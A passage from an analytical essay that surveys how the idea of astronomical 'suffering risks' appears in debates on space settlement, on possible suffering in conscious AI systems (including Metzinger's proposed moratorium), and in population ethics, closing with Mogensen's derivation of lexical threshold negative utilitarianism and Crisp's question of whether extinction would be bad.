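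The next step is what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Two neighbours who don't trust each other arm themselves as a precaution. Each takes the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and both arm further. This can end in war even if neither side wants one. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a remedy for mistrust between individuals, a "Leviathan", or state strong enough to keep order among its subjects. Torres argued that space is too big for a Leviathan to keep order.

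Torres puts the planet Gliese 581 d at 20.4 light-years from Earth, which is close by astronomical standards. If settlers there came under attack on 1 January 2100 and called Earth for help, the call would arrive in the spring of 2120. A fleet sent at once, travelling at a quarter of the speed of light, would take another 81.6 years and arrive at the start of 2202, 102 years after the call.

Deterrence kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union without a Leviathan, but Torres did not expect it to work in space. Deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked, and with billions of species there would be too many suspects. The weapons might also leave nobody to retaliate. Torres mentions redirected asteroids, lasers, and a particle accelerator that tips the universe into a more stable physical state, destroying everything in a bubble that expands at the speed of light.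 Defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and with these weapons a brief lag could be fatal. A civilisation might therefore strike first out of fear alone.

Torres also considered two more hopeful theories, as John Danaher reports in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). One is that democracies rarely fight one another, and the other is that trading partners rarely do. Torres answered that nothing guarantees that distant colonies will be democracies or will trade with one another.

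### A possible war or a probable one?

Danaher, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, summarized Torres's argument in three steps. Keeping the peace in space requires an interstellar Leviathan. Nobody will be able to build one, because of speciation, distance and future weapons. So if people settle space, they cannot avoid the possibility of a catastrophic war. He thought this was the best reading, although Torres seemed in some passages to make the stronger claim that war is likely.

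The choice between these readings matters. Torres recommended maximin in place of maxipok, and under maximin the mere possibility of the war is enough to count against settlement. But staying on Earth could also end terribly, for example in a permanent tyranny that tortures its subjects. Maximin therefore does not clearly rule out settlement, and anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability needs to know how likely the war is.

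Danaher objected that the argument strings together many causal claims, each possible and perhaps minimally plausible. If there were five such claims, and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent, which would be alarming. At 20 per cent each, it would be about 1 in 3,000. We can't tell from Torres's reasons which figure is nearer the truth.

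Danaher also doubted that distance makes war more likely. Hobbes's trap requires scarce resources and a visible rival for them, and colonies hundreds of light-years apart would have neither. An aggressor also has to cross the same distance as the police. If the attackers in the example came from Earth, they would travel for 81.6 years, but the light from their departure would arrive after 20.4 years, giving watchful settlers about 61 years' warning. So distance supports Torres's case only if weapons can cross space much more easily than help can, and the claims about future weapons are the most speculative part of the argument.

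### Ćirković's reply

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković answered Torres in the same journal in January 2019. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he called Torres's study the best of the arguments against settlement and agreed that suffering risks should be part of any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space, but he rejected Torres's Hobbesian picture.

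He first challenged the assumption that future beings will fight as humans do. Aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, he argued, and beings who copy their minds at will would lose them. His example was Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, whose uploaded minds have no genes to pass on and a whole galaxy to expand into. He accepted that divergent goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but wanted Torres to show that they would lead to war.

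This doesn't rule out the security dilemma, which requires only suspicion. It also fits badly with a later passage in Ćirković's paper. There he discussed the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any goal can accompany any level of intelligence, and denied that it makes every kind of posthuman species equally likely. He wrote that a species devoted to making spaceships would quickly defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would fill the universe with descendants who shared its values. That is natural selection among postbiological beings, working through conflict, which he had told Torres not to expect.

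Ćirković accused Torres of lumping together settlements at very different distances. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars. He thought delays of years or decades were comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. He saw none of the consequences that Torres attributes to settlement in general except on the scale of the galaxy, where messages would take thousands of years or more.

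Gottlieb is right about the solar system, but his comparison with empires is doubtful. His *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) relies on an online essay by Kevin Kohler about the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler concluded that a government can tolerate one-way travel times of at most about three months for messages and six months for armies. Mars is within these limits, since Mariner 7 took 128 days to get there in 1969. The nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far outside them. Gottlieb puts the limit of governable space at about six light-months, but a three-month limit on messages implies three light-months, because no message can travel faster than light. On either figure, Torres's distance premise is false for Mars and true for every other star.

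Torres had also written of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculated that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns to energy would release. This is a good objection to that extravagant claim, but it doesn't apply to redirected asteroids, which would be enough to ruin a planet.

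Ćirković's best argument is that an interstellar expedition would be slow and very hard to supply, while the defenders could concentrate their forces and, if desperate, destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Plunderers would do better at one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars, and zealots could broadcast their creed more easily than they could impose it. If defence is so much easier than attack, frightened neighbours also gain little by striking first, which greatly weakens the security dilemma. Torres assumed that attackers would have the advantage. Ćirković conceded that nobody had made a serious strategic study of interstellar war, so neither his assumption nor Torres's is well supported.

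Ćirković then argued that Torres's case against settling space also applies to Earth. He condensed it to the claims that settlement produces diversity and that diversity produces war. Technology will make people on Earth more diverse too, he argued, and enemies on Earth live within easy reach of each other. He concluded that anyone who accepts Torres's reasoning would have to suppress diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. He found this repugnant, and pointed out that the Holocaust and Stalin's purges came from attempts to impose uniformity.

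The condensed version omits the distance premise. Torres claimed that diversity leads to war where no common authority can keep the peace, and people on one planet can at least try to create such an authority. Ćirković's worry about the freedom they would lose by doing so is more persuasive. Torres had called this loss "the minor cost of some civilizational freedoms", but it is hard to know how minor it would be under a government strong enough to prevent all serious conflict.

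The reply ends by arguing that if humans stay on Earth, other species may settle the galaxy instead, and they might inflict more suffering than we would. If Torres were right about war in space, one of those species would also find Earth an easy target. In the Nautilus essay, Torres assumed that no other species could settle the universe. Nobody currently knows whether that is true. If it is, the objection fails, but if it isn't, delaying settlement is much less safe than it looks.

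### Suffering or annihilation?

Torres wrote in Nautilus that settling space could raise the probability of "the annihilation of the human race", but the essay doesn't mention suffering risks. Torres's journal article makes other predictions. Ćirković quotes one passage from it in which civilisations that aren't fighting "wallow in perpetual anxiety", and another in which someone, somewhere, runs simulations full of agony or creates new biospheres where wild animals suffer.

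Most of these outcomes are not clearly suffering risks as Sotala and Gloor defined the term. A bubble of destruction that travels at the speed of light would kill its victims without warning and cause no suffering. A long war with famine and captivity on thousands of planets could qualify, but Torres's steps don't show which kind of war to expect. Perpetual anxiety would be widespread, but the definition also requires severity, and many people lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades without their lives becoming agony.

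The simulations of beings in agony and the new biospheres fit the definition of a suffering risk much better. Torres expects them because, among so many future beings, somebody would create them. This argument doesn't depend on Hobbes, since it would hold even if all the colonies were at peace.

Many scattered settlements are harder to wipe out than one planet, but they also create more places where something horrible can happen. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post that takes up the warnings of Deudney and Torres, grants that many or most settlements might be vulnerable but questions whether all of them would be. The case against settlement is therefore stronger as an argument about suffering than as one about annihilation, although Torres's reasoning about war leads more directly to annihilation.

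Ćirković objected that Torres had ignored the happy simulations, which he thought would counterbalance the bad ones "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". His claim about those theories is mistaken. The strictest give no weight to happiness, and on LTNU no amount of happiness in other lives can make up for the worst suffering. But people with more moderate views do have to count the happy simulations, and Torres's "someone somewhere" argument is equally good evidence that these would exist.

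### Suffering without war

In *Risks of space colonization* (2021), also in *Futures*, the independent researcher Marko Kovic divided the dangers into three groups. Prioritisation risks arise when settlement takes resources away from dealing with more urgent threats or speeds up the invention of dangerous technology. Conflict risks include wars of independence, colonies founded by extremists, hostile aliens, and wars between colonies that could cause astronomical suffering. Aberration risks are unprecedented harms that nobody intends, and include "suffering risks" such as simulations and the spread of wildlife through settled space. Kovic considered these more uncertain than other existential risks but also more severe, partly because they threaten other species.

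Torres's and Kovic's peer-reviewed articles both connect taking wild animals into space with the term suffering risk. The issue had appeared earlier in informal writing. Tomasik's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014) urged future settlers to look for compassionate alternatives to new ecosystems. It also compared the decision to create such life with the theological problem of evil, the question of why a good God would make a world with so much pain.

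Animals have lived on Earth for roughly half a billion years. If every new planet had as much animal suffering each year as Earth has had on average, a thousand planets would take 500,000 years to match the total in Earth's past, and a million planets would take 500 years. By definition, a suffering risk must vastly exceed that total, so a few terraformed worlds would not amount to one for a very long time, but a galaxy full of them would. Baumann (2020) similarly held in *Thoughts on space colonisation* that small colonies are not s-risks, while large-scale expansion might increase the scale of suffering. He was more concerned about the technological capacity to create suffering than about the number of people or colonies.

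Ćirković also replied about animals, arguing that if humanity stays at home and dies out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and on any other planet that has them. This is true, but it doesn't justify adding more suffering. His argument would favour settlement only if the settlers helped the animals they found.

Directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other star systems with microbes, could also lead to suffering. Microbes almost certainly feel nothing, but animals might evolve from them. On Earth, animals appeared more than three billion years after the first microbes, so any suffering would begin long after the people who sent the probe could do anything about it. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt discusses this case in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book written partly for readers who study astronomical suffering. He argues that nobody should start an effectively irreversible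 process of settlement until robust constraints on suffering have been demonstrated. His examples of such processes include microbial probes, self-replicating probes and independent colonies able to expand further. His position is narrower than Torres's call for delay, since it would permit a research base on Mars that depended on Earth.

Kovic was less restrictive than either. He favoured weak negative utilitarianism, on which happiness counts but suffering counts for more, and concluded that settlement is worthwhile only if people work to reduce its risks. He proposed doing this through international governance. He argued that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has eroded and that its successor should be provisional and easy to revise, because nobody can foresee the problems. If Torres is right about distance, such rules can govern the solar system but not the stars, so they would have to reduce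 the risks of interstellar settlement before the first ships left.

### Weighing the whole future

Joseph Gottlieb, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, tried to say what one would need to know to settle the question. He had already published *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022) in the journal *Space Policy*, with "suffering risks" among its keywords. His 2023 chapter, in a book on interstellar travel, rests on four claims:

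1. Choices that affect civilisation's long-term course involve an astronomical amount of value or disvalue.
2. The welfare of individuals is a primary, but not the only, factor in deciding which outcome is better.
3. Only a being capable of conscious experience can have welfare.
4. Whether to concentrate on preventing extinction or on reducing suffering risks depends on whether the future's expected value is positive or negative, which depends in part on the ratio of future happiness to suffering and the weight one gives to each.

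For the first claim he offers a deliberately cautious estimate. He assumes a 1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the billion years that Earth will stay habitable, with 10 billion people per century. Over 10 million centuries that makes 10^17 people, and 1 per cent of that is an expected 10^15. Settling space could multiply this figure many times. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) similarly argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all the future's expected value or disvalue lies in scenarios where humanity or its descendants settle space.

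The fourth claim uses two numbers from work by Althaus. The e-ratio is the amount of happiness you expect in the future for each unit of suffering. The n-rate, essentially Althaus and Gloor's k, is the amount of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. If you would create a new world with 100 people in extreme suffering only if it also had at least 1,000 people in a utopia, your n-rate is 10. If you would require 10,000, your n-rate is 100.

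Suppose that both people expect 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that extinction counts as zero. They can fund one of two projects. One raises the chance of survival to 90 per cent, and the other cuts future suffering by a quarter without affecting happiness or survival.

| | n-rate of 10 | n-rate of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 50 − 10 = +40 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
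| Survival rises from 80 to 90 per cent | 0.1 × 40 = +4 | 0.1 × −50 = −5 |
| Suffering falls by a quarter | 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = +2 | 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = +20 |

The person with the lower n-rate should work on survival. The other should work on reducing suffering and would regard the survival project as harmful, even though the two agree on every fact about the future. But whether the future is good or bad overall doesn't always settle which project to choose. If the second project cut suffering by 60 per cent, it would be worth 4.8 to the person with the n-rate of 10, who should then choose it despite thinking the future is good.

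Settlement changes the scale of happiness and suffering, and perhaps also the ratio between them. If it multiplied both by a million, the two people would still disagree, with a million times as much at stake. But if settlers also spread wildlife or ran careless simulations, the ratio of happiness to suffering might fall from 50 to 8. A future with 50 units of happiness and one of suffering would then become one with 8 million units of happiness and a million of suffering. At an n-rate of 10, its net value would be −2 million, compared with +40 without settlement. Someone with fairly ordinary moral views would have good reason to oppose settlement in that case. Settlement's effect on the ratio matters at least as much as its effect on survival, and there is little evidence about how the ratio would change.

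Gottlieb was cautiously optimistic about the ratio. Like West, he blamed much suffering on the pursuit of efficiency and hoped that better technology would remove it. He added that raising cows in a space colony is impractical, so settlement would encourage people to develop meat grown from cells. This might help the animals now in factory farms, but it wouldn't affect wild animals or simulated minds. He acknowledged that these considerations don't show that the future will be good on balance.

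Gottlieb also narrowed the concept of a suffering risk. Since more people will almost inevitably mean more suffering, he thought that growth alone should not count as a catastrophe. He reserved the term for scenarios in which lives are "on the whole vastly worse than they would have been otherwise", for instance if aliens enslaved humanity and kept everyone in near-constant agony. This avoids the odd result that a happy civilisation could realise a suffering risk simply by being large. But it also excludes a future with 10^35 happy lives and 10^25 miserable ones, which was the original example of a suffering risk that need not be an existential one. Most of Torres's plausible scenarios, in which a minority of beings in a huge population suffer terribly, count as suffering risks only under the 2017 definition, which is based on the total amount of severe suffering.

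Gottlieb discussed six dangers from Deudney's book, among them war, totalitarian rule and the emergence of alien-like humans, and expected his answers to apply to Torres as well. He asked how each danger compares with what would happen anyway. He argued that cybernetic modification will go ahead on Earth, and that remote laboratories might make it safer. Superintelligent AI threatens colonists wherever they live, so moving to Mars gives them no reason to relax the rules on AI. He was less confident about war. In the novel series *The Expanse*, people born in the asteroid belt grow so unlike those on Earth that they bombard the planet with asteroids, and Gottlieb suspected that "there really may be an issue here".

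He was more critical of Kovic's example of a failed settlement, in which 2 billion people on Venus have chronic breathing problems and 500,000 on Mars suffer from radiation damage and wasting muscles. He argued that if their lives are still worth living, most reasonable moral theories would imply that a future with these people is better than one without them. That depends on the alternative, since the same theories might imply that the money would be better spent on Earth. The example is also too small to be a suffering risk under the 2017 definition.

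Pressed for an answer, Gottlieb said that we should colonise space, but had little confidence in the assumptions behind that conclusion. Tomasik, who has worried about this longer than the others, thinks settlement will probably increase total suffering. He still advises people who share his concern not to campaign against it. Many people care deeply about settling space, so he would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

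## How have philosophers of AI and consciousness used the term?

The simulations and machines in the debate about space settlement create suffering risks only if they can suffer. Philosophers of AI and consciousness have studied whether such systems can suffer, but few use the term "suffering risk". The article with the term in its title makes no argument about scale, while others describe enormous populations of suffering machines but use other terms.

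### Suffering without consciousness

Umbrello and Sorgner (2019) presented *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering* as the first paper on suffering risks from embodied AI, meaning AI with a robotic body, sensors and motors. Both worked at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is not one of the two centres behind the concept. They cite Althaus and Gloor's essay and Sotala and Gloor's paper, and quote the definition in a footnote, including its reference to astronomical scale.

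Umbrello and Sorgner start from the work of the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who uses "nonconscious cognition" for processing in the brain that never reaches awareness, though awareness depends on it. In a well-known experiment, people counting the passes in a basketball video often failed to notice a gorilla that appeared in plain view. Umbrello and Sorgner infer that cognition and consciousness are distinct. Hayles treats cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, and on that account machines can have it too.

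A body matters because of the frame problem, an AI system's difficulty in working out which of countless facts bear on its task. Programmers leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to write down, and a program that only manipulates symbols cannot supply them. A robot that acts in the world and gets feedback can learn what matters to its goals. Umbrello and Sorgner conclude that such a robot interprets its situation for itself and is therefore a nonconscious cogniser in Hayles's sense.

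Umbrello and Sorgner then need a kind of suffering that such a machine could undergo. They reject the view, which they attribute to the philosopher Peter Singer, that moral status depends on the capacity for pain. They think pain requires living tissue, so even a human mind copied onto a computer would lack moral status under that view. (A test based on the capacity for pain would not itself exclude a machine that really felt it.) They turn instead to Avishai Margalit, who understands dignity as not being humiliated. A humiliated being realises that others deny it the value it gives itself, and Umbrello and Sorgner think this realisation depends on cognition rather than consciousness. Their example is an advanced care robot whose patient ignores its prognosis. The robot might register this as a punishment, because it debases the robot's reason for existing.

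Umbrello and Sorgner's argument is weakest where it moves from unconscious processing to unconscious suffering. The basketball video shows that people can take in a scene without noticing the gorilla in it, but it gives no reason to think that the unnoticed gorilla makes them suffer. A car's navigation system also has a sensor and a goal, and when the driver ignores it, it simply works out a new route. Umbrello and Sorgner would say that it is not advanced enough, but they don't explain why a more advanced device would be worse off for being ignored. Their other evidence is that fetuses react as if in pain from about 20 weeks, before the brain has fully developed. But they also report that fetuses without a brain react in the same way, which suggests a reflex. They call their idea "wholly speculative" and admit that they have no full account of suffering outside consciousness.

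Umbrello and Sorgner's use of the term departs from the 2017 definition in both scale and severity. They give no reason to expect a large number of humiliated robots, and a patient's refusal to take advice is hardly comparable to agony. They could have argued for scale from their own premises, since the number of possible sufferers becomes vast if cognition without consciousness is enough for suffering. They note in passing that their thesis might extend beyond AI, but they set that wider question aside, so "suffering risk" in their paper means little more than a risk that a machine suffers. Their argument would lose nothing if the term were deleted, so the paper only mentions the concept, though very prominently.

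### Metzinger's conditions for suffering

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and former member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, proposes four necessary conditions for suffering. The first is consciousness. The second is a self-model, an inner picture of itself that the system experiences as "me", so that a pain belongs to someone. The third is negative valence, meaning that some of the states in this self-model feel bad. The fourth is transparency, meaning that the system cannot recognise those states as representations and step back from them, so it experiences them as real.

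The ignored care robot is assumed to fail the first condition, so on this account it does not suffer. Neither does a machine that has a damage sensor but no self-model. Since each condition is necessary, engineers could in principle build a conscious machine that never suffers by leaving one of them out. Metzinger's earlier chapter, *Suffering* (2016), offered a first working concept of suffering and derived six logically possible ways to minimise it.

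It is hard to know whether a given machine meets the conditions, since there is no agreed theory of consciousness and no accepted test for it in machines. A chatbot's reports of its feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to write from text in which people describe their own.

### The case for a moratorium

Metzinger's argument rests on pathocentrism, the principle that all and only beings that can suffer matter morally in their own right. If machines come to meet the conditions for suffering, their suffering counts, and it could spread quickly because people can copy software. Metzinger calls this danger an "explosion of negative phenomenology", where phenomenology means felt experience. In one of his examples, researchers run millions of AI models to study the long-term course of depression.

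Metzinger adds that separate lines of research may suddenly combine, so that conscious machines arrive sooner than anyone expects. No political party or ethics committee represents the beings at risk, either. In Sentience Institute's interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that people who want to minimise suffering "should always err on the side of caution".

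He therefore proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating consciousness in machines. Researchers would use the time to refine the ban with better evidence and ethical argument. They might lift it before 2050, extend it, or allow only certain kinds of conscious experience.

The explosion would be a suffering risk in the 2017 sense if it grew large enough, but the ban doesn't depend on its size and forbids even the first conscious machine. This is reasonable if nobody could stop the copying once it began. It also means that people who have never thought about the far future can support the ban.

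### Objections to the moratorium

Krzanowski (2024) makes the most direct criticism in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calling Metzinger's argument unsound because it rests on a category error. Krzanowski describes the consciousness that AI researchers might want as a set of "cognitive-like capacities" that would help machines with human tasks. A machine could have these capacities without feeling anything, so Metzinger would need a further argument to show that they would lead to large-scale suffering.

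The distinction between capacity and feeling is a good reply to anyone who infers suffering from competence. It is less effective against Metzinger, whose conditions for suffering start with felt experience and who would ban research that risks producing it. To defeat a precautionary argument, a critic has to show that the risk is negligible. The distinction does not show this, because capacity and feeling might still occur together, as they do in humans.

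The wording of the ban is a bigger problem, because a laboratory cannot "knowingly" risk something if nobody knows what produces it. If "knowingly" requires knowledge, almost every laboratory can carry on, but if awareness of a possibility is enough, the ban might cover much of ordinary AI research. Some theories tie consciousness to ways of processing information that engineers may adopt for other reasons. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, support the moratorium but list its start, length, scope and conditions for repeal as unresolved. They suggest that governments begin by withholding funds from projects whose declared aim is conscious AI. A ban might later cover strategically relevant research, such as work on self-models or on states that feel good or bad. These correspond to two of Metzinger's conditions, which gives regulators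 something more definite to look for.

Another objection is that machines without feelings may be more dangerous. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued that an AI system needs subjective experience to have empathy, and that systems without it may be "sociopaths". If he is right, a ban on conscious machines could increase a different suffering risk, since Sotala and Gloor feared a superintelligence that causes suffering because it lacks empathy. Fernandez and colleagues reply that consciousness may not be sufficient for moral understanding, and that a machine which suffers at human hands might turn against people. Their reply shows that conscious AI is not guaranteed to be safe, but it doesn't settle which kind of machine is safer on average, which someone worried about astronomical suffering would need to know.

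A ban also prevents happy machines. For someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible, a delay of three decades is a loss, which Metzinger's focus on suffering leaves out. The loss is small if the pause leads to better designs, and much larger if governments never lift the ban.

Whether a temporary ban on conscious AI could be lifted depends partly on whether something painless could regulate behaviour as pain does. Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, asked whether suffering must be part of any artificial intelligence "worth talking about" or is an accident of human evolution. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) treats pain and suffering as parts of a system that regulates behaviour and raises doubts about whether anything else could play that role. The scenario of suffering subroutines depends on the same question. If the doubts are justified,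 engineers will have to choose between capable machines that suffer and less capable ones that don't, and a temporary ban would only postpone that choice.

### Metzinger's links with the originating community

In 2015, Metzinger, Adriano Mannino, David Althaus, Lukas Gloor and others wrote a policy paper for the Effective Altruism Foundation on the opportunities and risks of AI. Althaus and Gloor's essay on astronomical suffering came out a year later. Fernandez and colleagues trace both parts of Metzinger's later proposal, the moratorium and more money for neglected research, to the policy paper.

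This shows that Metzinger had contact with the group, but not who influenced whom. He was already a well-known philosopher of consciousness, and his own essay on artificial suffering came out in the same year as the policy paper. He may have brought the idea of a moratorium to his co-authors, or they may have worked it out together. Either way, he had met the group before his 2021 paper, so it can't be treated as a discovery made without any contact with them.

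### Populations in the billions

In a position paper published in August 2024, Fernandez and her colleagues sort possible futures by whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They rate the four combinations by the risks of AI suffering, human disempowerment, geopolitical instability and human depravity. They consider AI suffering the most serious of these risks, and they think the worst combination is the one in which AI systems are conscious but society believes they aren't.

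Their first recommendation, not to build conscious AI intentionally, does little to prevent the worst combination from coming about by accident. They consider an accident very unlikely when they rate the danger of political conflict, but when they argue for better tests, they warn that consciousness might emerge as an unexpected capacity. Metzinger's wording is vague, but it at least tries to cover people who take the risk without intending the result.

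They express the size of the danger in a formula:

net suffering risk = p(C) × n × d

Here p(C) is the probability that a type of system is conscious, n is the number of such systems, and d is how badly they might suffer. Suppose 10 billion systems of one type have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and 10 million of another type are certainly conscious. If the possible suffering is equally severe, both groups score 10 million times d. But the first group would probably not suffer, and if it did, its total suffering would be a thousand times greater than the second group's. The 2017 definition depends on how bad the outcome would be, so it could count the first group as a suffering risk and exclude the second. The formula also has no threshold, so it gives a positive score even to a single suffering machine.

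The word "astronomical" has also come to cover smaller numbers. Fernandez and her colleagues use it, in quotation marks, for AI populations that outnumber living humans, which they expect to "number in the billions". Althaus and Gloor's example had 10^25 unhappy beings, a million billion times more than 10 billion. Billions of suffering machines would be a moral disaster, but they might take a very long time to exceed all past human and animal suffering on Earth. Elsewhere, Fernandez and her colleagues come closer to the 2017 sense when they warn of suffering on an unprecedented scale, possibly exceeding even that of the animals people use for food, industry and research.

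For that warning they cite the philosopher Leonard Dung. In the journal *Inquiry*, Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, wrote that such suffering "might potentially be astronomical" and asked how society should respond. He argues that a good approach should do the following:

- reduce suffering without causing comparable harm;
- give definite guidance;
- be feasible;
- avoid relying on knowledge that nobody has.

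The last requirement is a problem for people who simply want more research, since a reliable science of machine suffering may come too late. In a 2022 article on digital suffering in the same journal, Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley described research on digital minds as "morally treacherous". They proposed that engineers build only systems whose experiences people can infer from how the systems function, and keep those systems out of states that indicate suffering.

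### Does shared concern count as uptake?

The phrases these writers use for the danger look alike but mean different things:

| Work | Name for the danger | Scale required |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | Suffering risk | Vastly more than all suffering on Earth so far |
| Umbrello and Sorgner | Suffering risk | None in their argument |
| Metzinger | Explosion of negative phenomenology | None for the ban, though he fears rapid growth |
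| Dung | AI suffering risk | None in the phrase, though he thinks it could be astronomical |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Net suffering risk | None in the formula, though they expect billions |

"AI suffering risk" is the easiest of these terms to misread. Dung uses it to mean a risk that AI systems suffer, whether there are ten of them or 10^25. A search for "suffering risk" would find his article and the formula in the 2024 paper, although neither uses the 2017 definition. It would also rank Umbrello and Sorgner's paper near the top.

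Fernandez and her colleagues neither use the term "s-risk" nor cite the 2017 paper. Their argument about numbers comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's work on digital minds. Sotala and Gloor had also drawn on Shulman and Bostrom, so shared sources could explain the similar worries in the two papers. The 2024 paper has none of the features peculiar to the 2017 paper that would be a clearer sign of influence, such as its three kinds of suffering outcome, the near miss in AI alignment or the fallback goal. Fernandez and her colleagues concentrate on humans who exploit, neglect or fail to recognise conscious machines, and they discuss misaligned AI mainly as a threat to human control. In the 2017 paper, the superintelligence itself causes much of the suffering.

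Work that shares the concern without using the term or citing the literature on it is therefore parallel work, not uptake. The 2024 paper's first recommendation, to stop building conscious machines, does come from the originating community, since it descends, through Metzinger, from the policy paper that Althaus and Gloor helped to write. But Fernandez and her colleagues could adopt that proposal without the concept of a suffering risk.

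## Does population ethics support giving extreme suffering special weight?

People who agree about which machines and animals can suffer may still disagree about whether preventing their suffering matters more than preventing human extinction. Part of the disagreement is over the n-rate, the amount of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. Even someone with an n-rate of 100 would want humanity to survive if the future held 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

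Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) holds that no number of happy lives can make up for a sufficiently bad one. On this view, a future with 10^35 happy people and one such life is worse than an empty universe. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen derived LTNU from five principles that look much milder. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued the paper in 2022, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2024.

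### Five mild-looking principles

Mogensen gives each person a lifetime welfare level, which sums up how well the whole life goes. A life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. A population is a list of how many people live at each level. Three of his principles concern the structure of comparisons between populations:

- Completeness: of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good.
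- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking.

The fourth principle comes from a debate that the philosopher Derek Parfit began in 1984 with what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Tim Mulgan described a mirror image, the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that some vast number of people whose lives are almost but not quite worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony. According to Mogensen's contrary principle, some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

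His last principle, which he calls "always outweighable", is that any number of added good lives can be outweighed by enough bad lives, even if each bad life falls only just below zero.

### The derivation in small numbers

A life is "tortured" here if agony fills it, and "lousy" if it falls just short of being worth living. The first half of the proof shows that if three tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, so is a single tortured life.

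Suppose three tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, but one tortured life is not. Then, by completeness, one tortured life is at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say five. If we add a tortured life to both sides, separability implies that two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and five lousy ones. If we instead add five lousy lives to both sides of the original comparison, one tortured life and five lousy ones are at least as good as ten lousy ones. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as ten lousy ones. Repeating the argument shows that three are at least as good as fifteen, contradicting the claim that three are worse than any number. So one tortured life must also be worse than any number of lousy ones.

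For the second half, suppose we add 1,000 people with blissful lives to a world of 100 people. Adding enough lousy lives as well, say 20,000, would make the result worse than the original world. The table ranks three populations from best to worst.

| Population | Why it is worse than the one above |
|---|---|
| The 100 people alone | |
| The 100, with 1,000 blissful and 20,000 lousy lives | There are enough lousy lives to outweigh the blissful ones |
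| The 100, with 1,000 blissful lives and 1 tortured life | One tortured life is worse than 20,000 lousy ones, and everyone else is the same |

By transitivity, a population of 100 people is better than the same 100 people plus 1,000 blissful lives and one tortured life. Raising the number of blissful lives to a trillion doesn't change this. It might then take quadrillions of lousy lives to outweigh the blissful ones, but one tortured life is worse than all of those lousy lives too. So no number of blissful lives can compensate for one tortured life, as lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) holds.

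LTNU gives special weight to the depth of suffering, whereas the definition of a suffering risk also requires astronomical scale. Under LTNU, a single tortured life is enough to make the future worse than extinction. Each additional one makes it worse still, so preventing 10^25 tortured lives achieves far more than preventing one.

### Does LTNU make extinction desirable?

Mogensen says he isn't claiming that we should accept LTNU. In *Summary*, an account of the paper for general readers, Southan reports that Mogensen finds the view counterintuitive. Mogensen thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to make human extinction, or the extinction of all sentient life, desirable.

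In the magazine essay *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the Oxford moral philosopher Roger Crisp imagined an asteroid that would end all life on Earth, and asked whether someone able to deflect it should do so. He borrowed a test from the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis, which is to imagine living through all the experiences that an outcome contains. Crisp would decline to live through every pleasure and pain that will ever occur if life continues. He considered an hour of torture by electric shock, and thought it "not unreasonable" to hold that no amount of good could ever counterbalance it. If that is right, the best outcome would be to let the asteroid hit. Crisp concluded only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention.

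Crisp's evidence is testimony from people who have suffered severe pain. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, found it impossible to convey the pain. Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, wrote during a remission that she could not remember the pain. This testimony supports Crisp's claim that comfortable people underrate agony, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that no amount of good could offset it, since people who cannot remember a pain are badly placed to say that nothing could outweigh it.

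Crisp's threshold is also much easier to cross than Mogensen's. Someone who endures an hour of torture and then enjoys sixty good years may have a life well worth living, so it need not be a tortured life in Mogensen's sense. Torturers have already inflicted a great many hours of the kind Crisp describes, and almost nobody doubts that there will be more. Mogensen notes that LTNU's threshold could lie at misery so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever experience it. He adds that LTNU ranks outcomes but doesn't specify what anyone should do, so we might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the future will be.

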